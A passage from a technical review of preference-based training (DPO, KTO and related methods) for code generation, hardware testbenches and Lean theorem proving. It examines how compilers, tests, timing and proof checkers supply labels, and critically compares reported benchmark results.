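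The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% for the original model to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. Some of that rise may come from the supervised stage. Most of the improvement came early, and the scores then levelled off. Only about 39% of the final programs both compiled and were ones that GPT-4, the evaluator, judged correct. By that measure, more than four in ten of the programs that compiled were wrong, even though the training had included a judge of meaning. Nobody checked GPT-4's verdicts by running the programs on test inputs, and the researchers recommend adding unit tests.

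### Tests that already exist

The most trustworthy tests come from people who set programming problems and know the right answers. Miao and colleagues took their tests from programming sites. They name the small supply of such problems as the main limitation of their work, because it kept them from studying how the amount of data affects the result.

CodeQwen1.5, a code model with 7 billion parameters, also improved under stricter testing. Its score rose from 77.4% to 82.9% on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to each HumanEval problem, so its reported gains did not come only from learning to pass weak tests.

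Miao and colleagues also swapped pairs between two models of similar size, CodeQwen1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, so that each trained on programs the other had written. CodeQwen1.5 reached 86.0% on HumanEval with the other model's pairs and 87.8% with its own. DeepSeek-Coder's score on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, was 74.3% before training, 76.5% after training on its own pairs and 73.5% after training on CodeQwen1.5's. With CodeQwen1.5's pairs, it also fell below its starting score on two of the other three benchmarks. Both sets of pairs came from the same kind of tests, so wrong labels probably don't explain the drop. A pair seems to be more useful when it contrasts programs that the model might write itself, although some of these score differences amount to only a few problems.

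### Tests written by GPT-4

Most programming tasks come without tests. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write them. For each task, GPT-4 produced a reference solution and tests, and the researchers kept the tests only if the solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% of the attempts passed, depending on the dataset. This filter removes tests that contradict GPT-4's solution, but if GPT-4 misread the task, the solution and the tests can agree and both be wrong.

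The model in training then wrote 20 programs for each task, or 50 for a dataset with more complex instructions. A program that passed every test could become a chosen output, and one that failed any test a rejected output. The researchers paired chosen and rejected programs at random for DPO. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad, which let them use all the programs without pairing them.

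They first discarded the programs that did not run, which removed the pairs that a compiler would have supplied. Adding these programs back as rejected outputs did not consistently improve the results, probably because a model that already writes valid Python has little to learn from syntax errors. Phi-3 still had much to learn from compiler feedback on Structured Text, since 93% of its programs in that language failed to compile.

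Zhang and colleagues tested six models on HumanEval, MBPP and the stricter versions of both. DPO raised the average score of five models by roughly one to three points and slightly lowered the sixth's. KTO did better than DPO for five of the six, perhaps because it used more of the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the passing programs alone raised the average for two models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Miao and colleagues had found the same weakness in training only on a model's own successes.

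### CodeDPO's scores for programs and tests

A weaker model writes more incorrect tests, which a correct program may fail. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates how far to trust each test. It adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. A program scores higher when it passes credible tests, and a test becomes more credible when high-scoring programs pass it.

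The procedure for each task has five steps:

1. A language model writes 15 programs and a set of tests.
2. Every program runs against every test.
3. All programs and tests start with a score of 1.
4. The scores are updated together for ten rounds.
5. A program with a high score becomes the chosen output and one with a low score the rejected output. The researchers drop the pair if the scores are too close.

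With $c$ for a program, $t$ for a test and $k$ for the round, the update is

$$s_k(c) = (1-d)\,s_{k-1}(c) + d \sum_{t\,:\,c \text{ passes } t} s_{k-1}(t)$$

$$s_k(t) = (1-d)\,s_{k-1}(t) + d \sum_{c\,:\,c \text{ passes } t} s_{k-1}(c)$$

The number $d$ sets how much of a score comes from the latest results, and the researchers used 0.85. An invented example with three programs and three tests shows the effect:

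| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | pass | pass | fail |
| Program Q | pass | fail | fail |
| Program R | fail | fail | pass |

Q and R each pass one test, so counting passes would leave them tied. With $d$ set to 0.5 for easy arithmetic, the first round gives P a score of 1.5 and leaves Q and R at 1. Test 1 also rises to 1.5, because two programs pass it, while tests 2 and 3 stay at 1. In the second round P rises to 2 and R stays at 1, but Q rises to 1.25 because the test it passed now has a higher score. Because the method relies on agreement, it would also reward a mistake that most of the programs and tests shared.

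Zhang and colleagues checked the labels against HumanEval's real tests. The rank correlation between their scores and the programs' actual correctness was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Counting passed tests gave 0.77, and requiring a program to pass every generated test gave 0.61. Bad tests affect the last method most, because a single wrong one can fail a correct program.

They then trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, a small code model, on data built in several ways:

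| Training | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5% |
| DPO on random pairs | 21.3% |
| DPO, chosen program passes all generated tests | 34.8% |
| DPO, most tests passed against fewest | 37.2% |
| DPO, CodeDPO scores | 42.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best programs | 39.0% |

Better labels gave a better model, and random labels did real damage. But supervised fine-tuning alone achieved about 7.5 of the 10.5 points that CodeDPO gained, probably because the programs came from a much larger model, and a small model can learn a good deal by imitating one. The paper calls its data self-generated, but DeepSeekCoder-v2 generated both the programs and the tests. The models in PLUM and in the study by Miao and colleagues were trained on their own programs, which may be why supervised fine-tuning helped them so little.

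The complete dataset had 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, and cost about $80 to build. The training also added a term that rewards the model for making the chosen program more probable, which is one defence against likelihood displacement. The best result came from Magicoder-S-DS, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which rose from 73.2% to 83.5% on HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, it rose from 10.7% to 16.3% on the medium problems but only from 0.1% to 0.7% on the hard ones. The labels do not measure security, and the researchers suggest adding static analysis in the future.

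### DSTC and tests written by the model itself

*DSTC* does without the larger model. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, the model to be trained, wrote its own programs and tests. The method then picks two programs and two tests, and the table above can show how:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests, here P.
2. The chosen test is the hardest that P passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass. This is test 2.
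3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails, here test 1.
4. The rejected program must fail that test and pass the fewest tests overall. Only R fails test 1, so it is R.

Passing a hard test is better evidence that a program is correct than passing an easy one, and failing an easy test is better evidence that it is wrong than failing a hard one. The method produces no DPO pair when a step has no solution, for instance because every program passes every test.

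The final step attaches a test to each program. The chosen output is program P, then a sentence saying that the code should satisfy the following test, then test 2. The rejected output has the same form, with R and test 1. Even if a test misstates the task, the label is correct in that the chosen program passes its attached test and the rejected program fails its own. But a wrong program can still be chosen if its attached test shares its mistake.

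The researchers measured the quality of the pairs with tests written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The chosen program passed and the rejected one failed in 36.9% of pairs, compared with 26.2% for a simpler baseline. Overall, 51.9% of chosen programs and 16.7% of rejected ones were correct. It follows that the two programs did not differ in correctness in about 61% of pairs (both were wrong in 46% and both right in 15%), while the label was reversed in fewer than 2%.

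DPO on these pairs raised the model's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 74.4%, a gain of four problems, while the baseline's pairs lowered it to 70.1%. The gap was much larger with KTO, which gave 73.8% for DSTC and 62.8% for the baseline. The paper argues that both the selection rule and the attached tests are necessary. The evidence is stronger for the selection rule, since leaving out the attached tests lowered four of eight scores but raised three.

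### Does the source of the tests matter?

Some of these studies trained the same models, which allows a rough comparison. All the figures below are for DPO.

| Source of tests | Model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming sites (Miao and colleagues) | CodeQwen1.5 7B | 82.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 (PLUM) | CodeQwen1.5 7B | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Programming sites (Miao and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 76.8% | 78.7% |
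| GPT-4 (PLUM) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.4% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 (PLUM) | Magicoder-S-DS 6.7B | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-v2 (CodeDPO) | Magicoder-S-DS 6.7B | 73.2% | 83.5% |
| The model itself (*DSTC*) | StarCoder2 15B | 72.0% | 74.4% |

CodeQwen1.5 gained more from existing tests and DeepSeek-Coder gained more from GPT-4's tests, so neither source is clearly better. CodeDPO's large gain comes from its larger dataset and a stronger model's programs as well as its tests. The two studies of Magicoder-S-DS report scores before training that differ by 3.6 points, which is more than several of the gains in the table. These 2024 scores for small models help in comparing labels but are weak evidence of how well current models write code.

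### Measuring which program is faster

Running time can rank programs that tests have shown to be correct. CodeDPO assumes that the tests passed by its highest-scoring program are reliable, and times the other programs only on those tests. After training on pairs ranked by correctness and pairs ranked by speed, models wrote programs that ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as before, on problems they had solved both before and after training.

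Timing needs care because the differences between programs are often small. Yu (2026), in *SkelDPO*, collected 300 correct programs for one problem and found that most ran between 1 and 1.5 times as fast as the slowest. Other work on the machine could easily reverse the order of two such programs. Yu therefore ran each program 50 times, repeated the measurement in separate processes, and excluded programs whose times varied by more than about 1%. Yu drew the pairs from the five fastest and five slowest correct programs for each problem. Some differences are large enough that these precautions aren't needed. To remove duplicates from a list, a program that used a set took 3 milliseconds and one that used nested loops took 27, much like D and C in the earlier example.

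Because standard DPO ignores the size of a speed advantage, Nichols, Polasam and colleagues, in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast HPC Code*, changed the loss to take it into account. In the notation used for DPO above, their method, direct performance alignment, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)] - \mu\big), \qquad \mu = \min\!\Big(3,\ \frac{\text{running time of } y_l}{\text{running time of } y_w}\Big)$$

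The chosen program $y_w$ is the fast one. With the extra term $\mu$, the model must separate the two programs further before the loss becomes small. At the start of training, the gradient from each pair has a weight of 0.5 in standard DPO. Here the weight is 0.82 if the slow program takes 1.5 times as long as the fast one, and 0.95 if it takes three times as long or more. The cap of 3 prevents a few extremely slow programs from dominating the training.

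Their main data were millions of solutions from programming contests, which they ran and timed. They added 10,000 examples of fast and slow code written by Google's Gemini, many of them for parallel computing. Nobody timed those programs, so $\mu$ is 0 for them and the label is only Gemini's claim about which is faster. In 5% of the contest pairs, they replaced the slow program with an incorrect one to discourage code that is fast but wrong.

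The researchers first gave DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B supervised fine-tuning on fast programs. They then trained one copy with direct performance alignment and another with reinforcement learning, using measured speed as part of the reward. On 100 contest problems left out of the training, the results were:

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Speed relative to the median human solution |
|---|---|---|
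| Original | 59.0% | 5.1× |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.4% | 12.3× |
| Direct performance alignment | 64.8% | 17.0× |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 18.5× |

Direct performance alignment, a variant of DPO, made the programs faster but lowered correctness by 7.6 points. Too few of the rejected outputs may have been incorrect programs to teach the model to avoid errors, whereas the reinforcement learning run gave a penalty of −1 for every wrong contest solution the model wrote. When Nichols and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, however, direct performance alignment raised correctness on these problems from 51.2% to 60.8%. Reinforcement learning was still better on both speed and correctness, and it produced the speed-ups reported in the paper's abstract. It took about 40 hours of training, compared with 18 for direct performance alignment.

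A label based on a program's running time on one machine might not hold on another. The researchers timed programs produced by the reinforcement learning models on an AMD and an Intel processor and found similar speed-ups, partly because the models had learned general improvements such as better algorithms and data structures.

### SkelDPO and the parts that make code fast

Labelling one of two whole programs as faster doesn't show why it is faster. Yu tried to address this by adding pairs of "skeletons". The method makes one skeleton by keeping only the tokens that all the fast programs for a problem share and masking the rest, and makes the other from the slow programs in the same way. The model trains on 2,880 pairs of complete programs and 2,880 pairs of skeletons, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 in the loss. The skeleton labels point to parts of a program, but the method selects those parts by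 finding shared tokens, not by timing each part.

Yu compared this with DPO on whole fast and slow programs, using five models. On Mercury, a benchmark of 256 LeetCode problems, the skeletons raised the share of correct programs by 1.6 to 4.3 points and the speed score, which compares each program with reference solutions, by 1.3 to 4.8 points. The abstract gives a higher range of 3 to 7.

The speed score seems to count a wrong program as zero. If so, it can rise because the model solves more problems, even if its correct programs are no faster. Dividing the score by the share of correct programs gives a rough idea of how fast the correct ones were. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.71 when Yu added the skeletons, and it also fell for two of the other four models. Much of the improvement on Mercury may therefore have been in correctness. On the second benchmark, ENAMEL,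 the gains in the speed score ranged from almost nothing to 3.8 points. The results date from April 2026, but they cover only models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Coverage as a label for hardware tests

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog and check them in simulation before manufacture. A testbench is a program that feeds signals to the simulated circuit. One measure of its quality is coverage, the share of the circuit's code that the signals exercise. In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) used coverage to label pairs of testbenches, so their model learned to write testbenches rather than circuits.

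For each circuit, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote two testbenches. A simulator measured how many of the circuit's lines and branches each testbench reached, and its "functional" coverage, the share of behaviours on its own list that it triggered. The testbench with the higher average of the three measures became the chosen output, and one that did not compile became the rejected output. This produced 182,870 pairs.

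The researchers also made training depend on the size of the gap, but unlike Nichols and colleagues, they did so by multiplying $\beta$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the difference in coverage. If that number is proportional to the difference, a pair with a gap of 40 percentage points initially has ten times the effect on training of a pair with a gap of four. Near-ties therefore have little influence, and there is no need to choose a threshold for discarding them.

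The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and had each write 20 testbenches per circuit. When only the best of the 20 counted, training raised code coverage by up to 77%. The largest trained model also beat Claude Sonnet 3.5 on this measure, but Claude was still ahead on the average of all 20. The main results came from training on a private, higher-quality dataset, which worked better than the pairs the researchers released. In their comparison, scaling $\beta$ by coverage also worked better than standard DPO or supervised fine-tuning.

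Functional coverage is the weakest part of the label. The model writes the list of behaviours to be covered as part of the testbench, so a short, easy list can score well. Nadimi and colleagues accept that a good score shows only that the model can write a list that compiles. A testbench can also score well on line and branch coverage by exercising every line and branch of a faulty circuit without checking whether the outputs are right.

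## Labels on single steps: proof assistants and parts of programs

DPO compares whole outputs, so when a 40-line program is rejected because of one wrong line, training also lowers the probability of the other 39. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output led to its label. Proof assistants make this easier because they check a proof one step at a time. Programs have no such natural steps, so researchers have had to find other ways to locate the faulty part.

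### What one wrong line does to the rest

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, worked out the effect for two programs that differ in only one place. In their example, both programs have 17 lines and differ only in line 16, where the chosen one correctly computes $x^2 - y^2$ and the rejected one computes something else. Let $p$ be the shared opening, $m_w$ and $m_l$ the right and wrong versions of the line, and $s$ the shared ending. The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so DPO's margin splits into two parts:

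$$\beta\,[\Delta(m_w \mid p)-\Delta(m_l \mid p)] \;+\; \beta\,[\Delta(s \mid p, m_w)-\Delta(s \mid p, m_l)]$$

The opening cancels because it is the same text after the same prompt. Training on the first bracket makes the model prefer the right line. The second bracket also rewards the model for making the ending less probable after the wrong line, even though line 17 is correct whatever line 16 contains.

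In a pair this similar the harm may be small, because training also raises the probability of the same ending after the right line, which partly offsets the decrease. But if two programs have little text in common and the rejected one contains a correct helper function, DPO makes that function less probable with no offsetting increase from the chosen program.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a small trusted program can check. At each point in a proof, Lean shows a state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. The user enters a tactic, a command such as "rewrite this expression using that lemma". Lean either rejects the tactic with an error or returns a new state. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

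A language model can take the user's place, receiving the state as its prompt and outputting one tactic. A search program tries several of the model's tactics from each state, usually following the most probable sequences first, until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Two tactics from the same state form a preference pair, whose label applies to a single step.

Researchers have used three rules to label such steps:

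- **Validity:** a tactic that Lean accepts beats one that it rejects.
- **Goal count:** a tactic scores higher when it leaves fewer goals open.
- **Finished proof:** a tactic on a completed proof beats alternatives from the same state that failed or led to no proof within the search budget.

An invented example shows how these rules can disagree. Suppose the available facts are `hp`, which states that p is true, and `hq`, which states that q is true. The goal is to prove "p and q". The model offers three tactics:

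| Tactic | Lean's response | Valid | Goal-count score | On a finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exact hp` | Error, because `hp` proves only p | no | 0 | no |
| `exfalso` | Replaces the goal with "false" | yes | 1.39 | no |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into p and q | yes | 0.95 | yes |

The tactic `exfalso` begins an argument by contradiction. Lean accepts it here, but the facts do not contradict each other, so the proof cannot be completed this way. After `constructor`, two short tactics finish the proof.

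`exfalso` and `constructor` tie under the validity rule. The goal-count rule ranks `exfalso` higher because `constructor` turns one goal into two. Only the finished-proof rule ranks `constructor` higher. The goal-count rule would also penalize induction, which splits one statement into a base case and an inductive step.

### LeanListener: valid steps and open goals

The scores in the table come from the formula that Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) used for LeanListener, their system in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*. A rejected tactic scores 0, and an accepted one scores

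$$2\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{(g_{\text{before}}-g_{\text{after}})/2}\big)$$

where $g$ is the number of open goals. They used these scores as rewards for GRPO, not as labels for DPO. For the three tactics above, GRPO would compute advantages of about −1.3, 1.1 and 0.3, so it would favour the dead end over the useful step.

The researchers started from ReProver, an existing prover that looks up relevant lemmas before proposing a tactic. Many of its failures came from tactics that Lean rejected. For each state in a collection of human-written proofs, the model proposed eight tactics, the researchers added the human's tactic if it was missing, and Lean ran them all. Each DPO pair contained a tactic that Lean accepted, labelled as preferred, and one that it rejected. Some experiments paired the tactics at random, and others concentrated on pairs in which the model ranked the rejected tactic higher.

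They compared offline training, on 251,000 pairs sampled once beforehand, with semi-online training, in which an updated copy of the model took over the sampling every 50 steps. (They call the second kind online.)

| Training | Valid tactics among the top eight | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReProver) | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Offline DPO, validity labels | 34.9–37.8% | 31.3–36.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, validity labels | 44.8% | 50.3–50.9% |
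| Semi-online GRPO, goal-count scores | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Offline DPO seriously damaged the model, and the average tactic grew from 22 tokens to more than 110. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that the model learned to prefer length because the accepted tactics in their pairs tended to be longer. Their figures offer little support for this, since the tactics that Lean accepted from the original ReProver were shorter than average. The model may also have drifted towards long tactics that appeared in none of the pairs, which training on a fixed set of pairs cannot correct.

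The semi-online result is more informative about the labels. After DPO, Lean accepted the model's tactics more often, but the model proved about two percentage points fewer theorems.

Training with GRPO on goal-count scores produced a model that proved 0.45 percentage points more of the theorems than ReProver and took up to 20% less time. This training differed from the DPO training in both method and label, so comparing the two does not show how much the goal counts contributed. The GRPO model missed only one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in one step. It missed more of those that needed several steps, as one might expect when the reward is based on a single step.

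### CuDIP: scoring a step by what follows

Shi, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CuDIP*, scored a tactic by the share of proof searches that succeeded after it. Their prover proposed 32 tactics for a state and ran ten searches from the state that each tactic produced. In the example above, `exfalso` would score 0 and `constructor` would probably score close to 1. Two tactics formed a DPO pair if their scores differed by more than a threshold.

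Scoring 2,000 states this way can require 640,000 searches, so the researchers scored only 2,000 in each round and trained a language model to predict the scores for the rest. Lean therefore supplied only some of the labels directly. Training took four rounds of DPO, starting with states one step from the end of a known proof and moving to states further away.

On the test half of MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems, all three provers improved on supervised fine-tuning:

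| Prover | Supervised fine-tuning | After CuDIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 34.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.7% | 36.4% |

On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, gains were 1.6 to 2.2 points. Little of the improvement seems to come from the detailed scores. In a separate comparison with Mathstral, adding them raised the MiniF2F result from 35.6% to 36.0%, a difference of one problem, and left ProofNet unchanged at 11.6%. Training in rounds helped more, since one round on all the data reached only 36.4% on MiniF2F.

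### OptProver: finished proofs against their alternatives

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) applied the finished-proof rule while adapting a prover from olympiad problems to optimization, the mathematics of finding minima and maxima. They started with BFS-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model that proposes single tactics for a best-first search. Fine-tuning it directly on textbook proofs made it worse. It learned to write valid tactics in the textbooks' style that often failed to advance the proof.

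They turned instead to expert iteration, in which the model searches for proofs and then trains on the ones it finds. The same searches supplied the preference pairs. For each state on a completed proof, the chosen output was the tactic that led to the proof, and the rejected output was another tactic that the search had tried from that state. Lean did not accept some of these alternatives. Others were "stagnant", meaning that Lean accepted them but the search ran out of budget without finding a proof.

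The test set was a new benchmark of 400 optimization theorems:

| Training | Proved in one attempt | Proved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| Expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| Expert iteration, then DPO | 31.00% | 52.00% |
| The same, with stagnant tactics | 36.25% | 53.50% |
| The same, with token weights instead | 36.25% | 54.25% |
| The same, with both | 37.75% | 55.25% |

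Most of the improvement came from expert iteration. Adding stagnant tactics to DPO then solved 21 more problems in one attempt, but only six more in 32 attempts. This makes sense if the labels mainly help the search avoid useless branches, because extra attempts can do much the same with more computing time.

The benefit also varied by subject. On the 135 problems about convexity, ordinary DPO left the single-attempt score unchanged at 39.26%, and adding stagnant tactics lowered the score for 32 attempts from 62.22% to 60.00%.

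Token weights gave a similar overall gain without stagnant tactics. They reduce the influence of tokens to which the reference model assigns a low probability. With the best setting, a token with a probability of one half has a weight of 0.54, and one with a probability of one tenth has a weight of 0.11. This weighting also distributes credit within an output, but it is based on the reference model's probabilities and does not check which tokens were right.

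### Steps that the search did not finish

A stagnant label shows that a particular search failed, which is weaker than showing that the step was bad. Li and colleagues illustrate the label with this inequality, in which all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are positive:

$$\sum_i \Big(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\Big) \ge 0$$

The stagnant tactic splits off $\sum_i v_i$ as a separate sum. The remaining sum can be negative (with a single term and $u = v = 1$, it equals −1), so a prover that tries to show that each sum is non-negative will fail. The mistake is in treating the sums separately after the split. They still add up to the original expression, and applying the same lemma in reverse recombines them. A longer search or a better prover could therefore complete a proof that begins with this tactic, although Li and colleagues conclude that the split makes the proof impossible.

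They accept that some rejected tactics might lead to a proof with unlimited computing, but argue that a quick route should still be preferred to a slow one. That is reasonable for a prover with a fixed budget, but it makes the label depend on what the current model can finish. The scores in *CuDIP* have the same weakness, since a promising step whose continuation is too hard for the prover gets 0 out of 10, just like a dead end. Training on such labels could turn a model away from unfamiliar methods before it is strong enough to use them. Repeating the search from a sample of rejected tactics with a much larger budget would show how many labels are wrong.

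### Comparing a failed program with its repair

An unfinished program usually cannot run, so nobody can test code line by line as it is written. Target-DPO instead compares a failed program with a repaired version. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the method under its earlier name, *IterPref*.

GPT-4o wrote programming tasks with solutions and tests. When a solution failed, the researchers collected the error messages and had a language model revise the program, up to five times. These revisions raised the share of programs that passed from 36.7% to 67.5%. The final version became the chosen output, and an earlier failed version became the rejected one. The researchers then compared the two line by line to find the lines of the failed program that were missing from the repaired one. The DPO loss included only those lines of the rejected program but all of the chosen program, so training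 no longer lowered the probability of correct code that the two versions shared.

Wu and colleagues limited only the rejected side to the changed lines, and this difference between the two sides proved necessary. When they also limited the chosen side, the model lost its basic ability to write programs. Scores also fell when they included one or two lines around each change on the rejected side.

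Training on the same set of about 59,000 pairs gave higher scores with Target-DPO than with ordinary DPO. DeepSeek-Coder 7B's average over nine benchmark scores stayed at 45.5% with DPO and rose to 48.8% with Target-DPO. CodeQwen1.5's average fell from 49.3% to 47.0% with DPO and rose to 52.5% with Target-DPO. The comparison exaggerates Target-DPO's advantage, because the two programs in each pair are nearly identical and ordinary DPO handles such pairs badly.

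Supervised fine-tuning on the repaired programs alone is a stronger baseline. It raised CodeQwen1.5's average over four HumanEval and MBPP scores from 77.7% to 80.8%, compared with 82.2% for Target-DPO. Imitating correct programs, without any labels on errors, therefore produced about two thirds of the gain on these benchmarks.

### Rewriting one block of a correct program

Ren and colleagues avoided having to search for the error by starting from a program known to be correct. Many code models can fill in the middle, which means writing a missing passage when given the text before and after it. The researchers used this ability in four steps:

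1. A parser divides a correct solution into blocks, such as a loop, a condition or a function.
2. The researchers remove one block, and the model writes five replacements.
3. Each replacement goes back into the program, and the tests run on the whole.
4. A replacement that passes becomes the chosen output and one that fails becomes the rejected output.

The rest of the program is correct, so a failure must come from the new block or from how it fits the surrounding code. The DPO loss is computed only on the tokens in the block. Training starts with short blocks and moves on to longer ones.

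One solution can yield many pairs this way, which is useful because the training set had only 5,000 problems. But the number of pairs does not seem to explain the results. In a comparison that apparently matched the amount of data, whole-program DPO lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B from 70.7% to 66.5%, while the block method raised it to 75.6%.

*Focused-DPO* (2025) also concentrates the loss on part of the program, choosing the parts where errors are most likely. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, it matched their method on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS for the 3-billion-parameter model, but did worse on LiveCodeBench.

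### Testing each function separately

Nechnech and colleagues divide programs in another way, into functions, and label each one. A large code model first rewrites a correct solution as several small functions. The model in training sees their names and descriptions and writes the code for each one. The researchers test each new function by inserting it into the correct solution and leaving the other functions unchanged. Labels from tests proved more reliable than labels from a language-model judge. The training loss uses KTO rather than DPO and combines a label for the whole program with a label for each function.

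A repair experiment gives good evidence that these labels mark the real fault. The researchers took failing programs in which some functions had passed their tests and others had failed. Replacing the failed functions with correct ones repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed.

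The gains from training were much smaller. The table compares all three approaches with whole-program DPO on the same starting model. Each cell lists the DPO score first. BigCodeBench tests whether models can combine calls to many different library functions. The studies used different versions of LiveCodeBench, so the rows are not comparable.

| Method and model | HumanEval | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
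|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-DPO, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 69.5 → 76.2 | 67.2 → 65.3 | 37.9 → 37.8 | 20.4 → 21.8 |
| Target-DPO, CodeQwen1.5 7B | 79.3 → 89.6 | 69.0 → 69.8 | 36.1 → 39.9 | 15.5 → 18.1 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.4 → 75.6 | 63.8 → 64.8 | 28.6 → 29.2 | 7.8 → 10.8 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.4 → 90.9 | 71.4 → 74.3 | 41.8 → 41.8 | 17.5 → 18.3 |
| Function labels (KTO), Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 69.5 → 70.1 | 56.3 → 54.8 | 24.5 → 24.8 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
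| Function labels (KTO), Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 85.4 → 87.8 | 63.0 → 63.0 | 36.0 → 36.7 | 11.2 → 12.7 |
| Function labels (KTO), DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 79.9 → 79.9 | 64.3 → 64.8 | 34.7 → 34.7 | 12.7 → 13.1 |

Part of the gain from function labels comes from using KTO. Compared with whole-program KTO, function labels did not change the 3-billion-parameter model's HumanEval and BigCodeBench scores. They raised its LiveCodeBench score from 11.6% to 12.7% and its score on the hardest BigCodeBench problems from 11.5% to 12.8%, a gain of two problems out of 148.

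Nechnech and colleagues also tested Target-DPO but did not see its large gains on their models. On Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, it only matched DPO on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. On the 1.5B version, it lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 5.2% before training to 1.9%.

The label on a function can contradict the label on its program. In 1,397 of the 11,440 training examples for the 3-billion-parameter model, the program passed while at least one of its functions failed. When the researchers ignored the function labels in contradictory cases, nearly all the benefit over whole-program KTO disappeared. They suggest that the function tests can cover unusual inputs that the original tests miss. It can also happen that every tested function passes but the program fails. The function labels then reward all the tested parts, much as the validity rule rewards a tactic that leads nowhere, and only the label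 on the whole program shows that something is wrong.

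## How the choice of pairs changes what DPO learns

Training on a single step or function changes which tokens a label affects, but the loss still treats the label as a human choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, people disagree most often about outputs of nearly equal quality, so the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two outputs are. An engine or checker normally gives the same answer every time, so its labels do not show DPO whether an advantage is slight or decisive. The loss also does not limit how wide the margin between the two outputs becomes. DPO can make both outputs less probable, which is especially risky for tasks with few correct answers.

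### Slight and decisive advantages

Let $m = \beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]$ be DPO's margin. The loss on one pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which doesn't include how much better the chosen output is. In the earlier chess example, move A's lead over move C (28.8 percentage points) therefore counts the same as its lead over move B (1.4 points). If people compared A with B many times, their labels would split almost evenly, which would keep the margin small. An engine searching to a fixed depth would label A as better every time, so its labels would not limit the margin in this way.

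A minimum gap removes the slightest preferences but treats all the remaining pairs alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the size of the gap back into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the two outputs, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. The speed margin that Nichols and colleagues used for code has the same form.

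In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and took the logarithm of the gap. If $d$ is the gap, the loss then simplifies to $\log(1+d\,e^{-m})$, and a pair's weight at the start of training is $d/(1+d)$ instead of 0.5. If chances of winning are written as fractions, the weight is 0.22 for A over C and 0.013 for A over B, a ratio of about 17. If they are written in percentage points, the weights are 0.97 and 0.58. The weights therefore depend heavily on the choice of unit, and Amini and colleagues accept that the right scaling may depend on the task.

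In one experiment, GPT2-Large was trained to write positive film reviews, using pairs labelled by a classifier's scores. The experiment compared DPO with and without the offset at many values of $\beta$. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all the runs that no other run beat on both positivity and closeness to the original model used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, the offset cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO without it barely changed toxicity. The advantage was smaller for summaries, where the scores came from people. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to DPO's 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. None of these experiments used an engine or a test suite.

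A pass-or-fail checker has no gap to restore, because every pair contains one pass and one failure. For a checker with several levels (does not compile, fails a test, passes), the builder could assign each pair a strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets margins from such graded strengths, with equal steps as the default. Equal steps are an assumption, because nothing in the compiler's output shows that fixing a syntax error is worth as much as fixing the logic.

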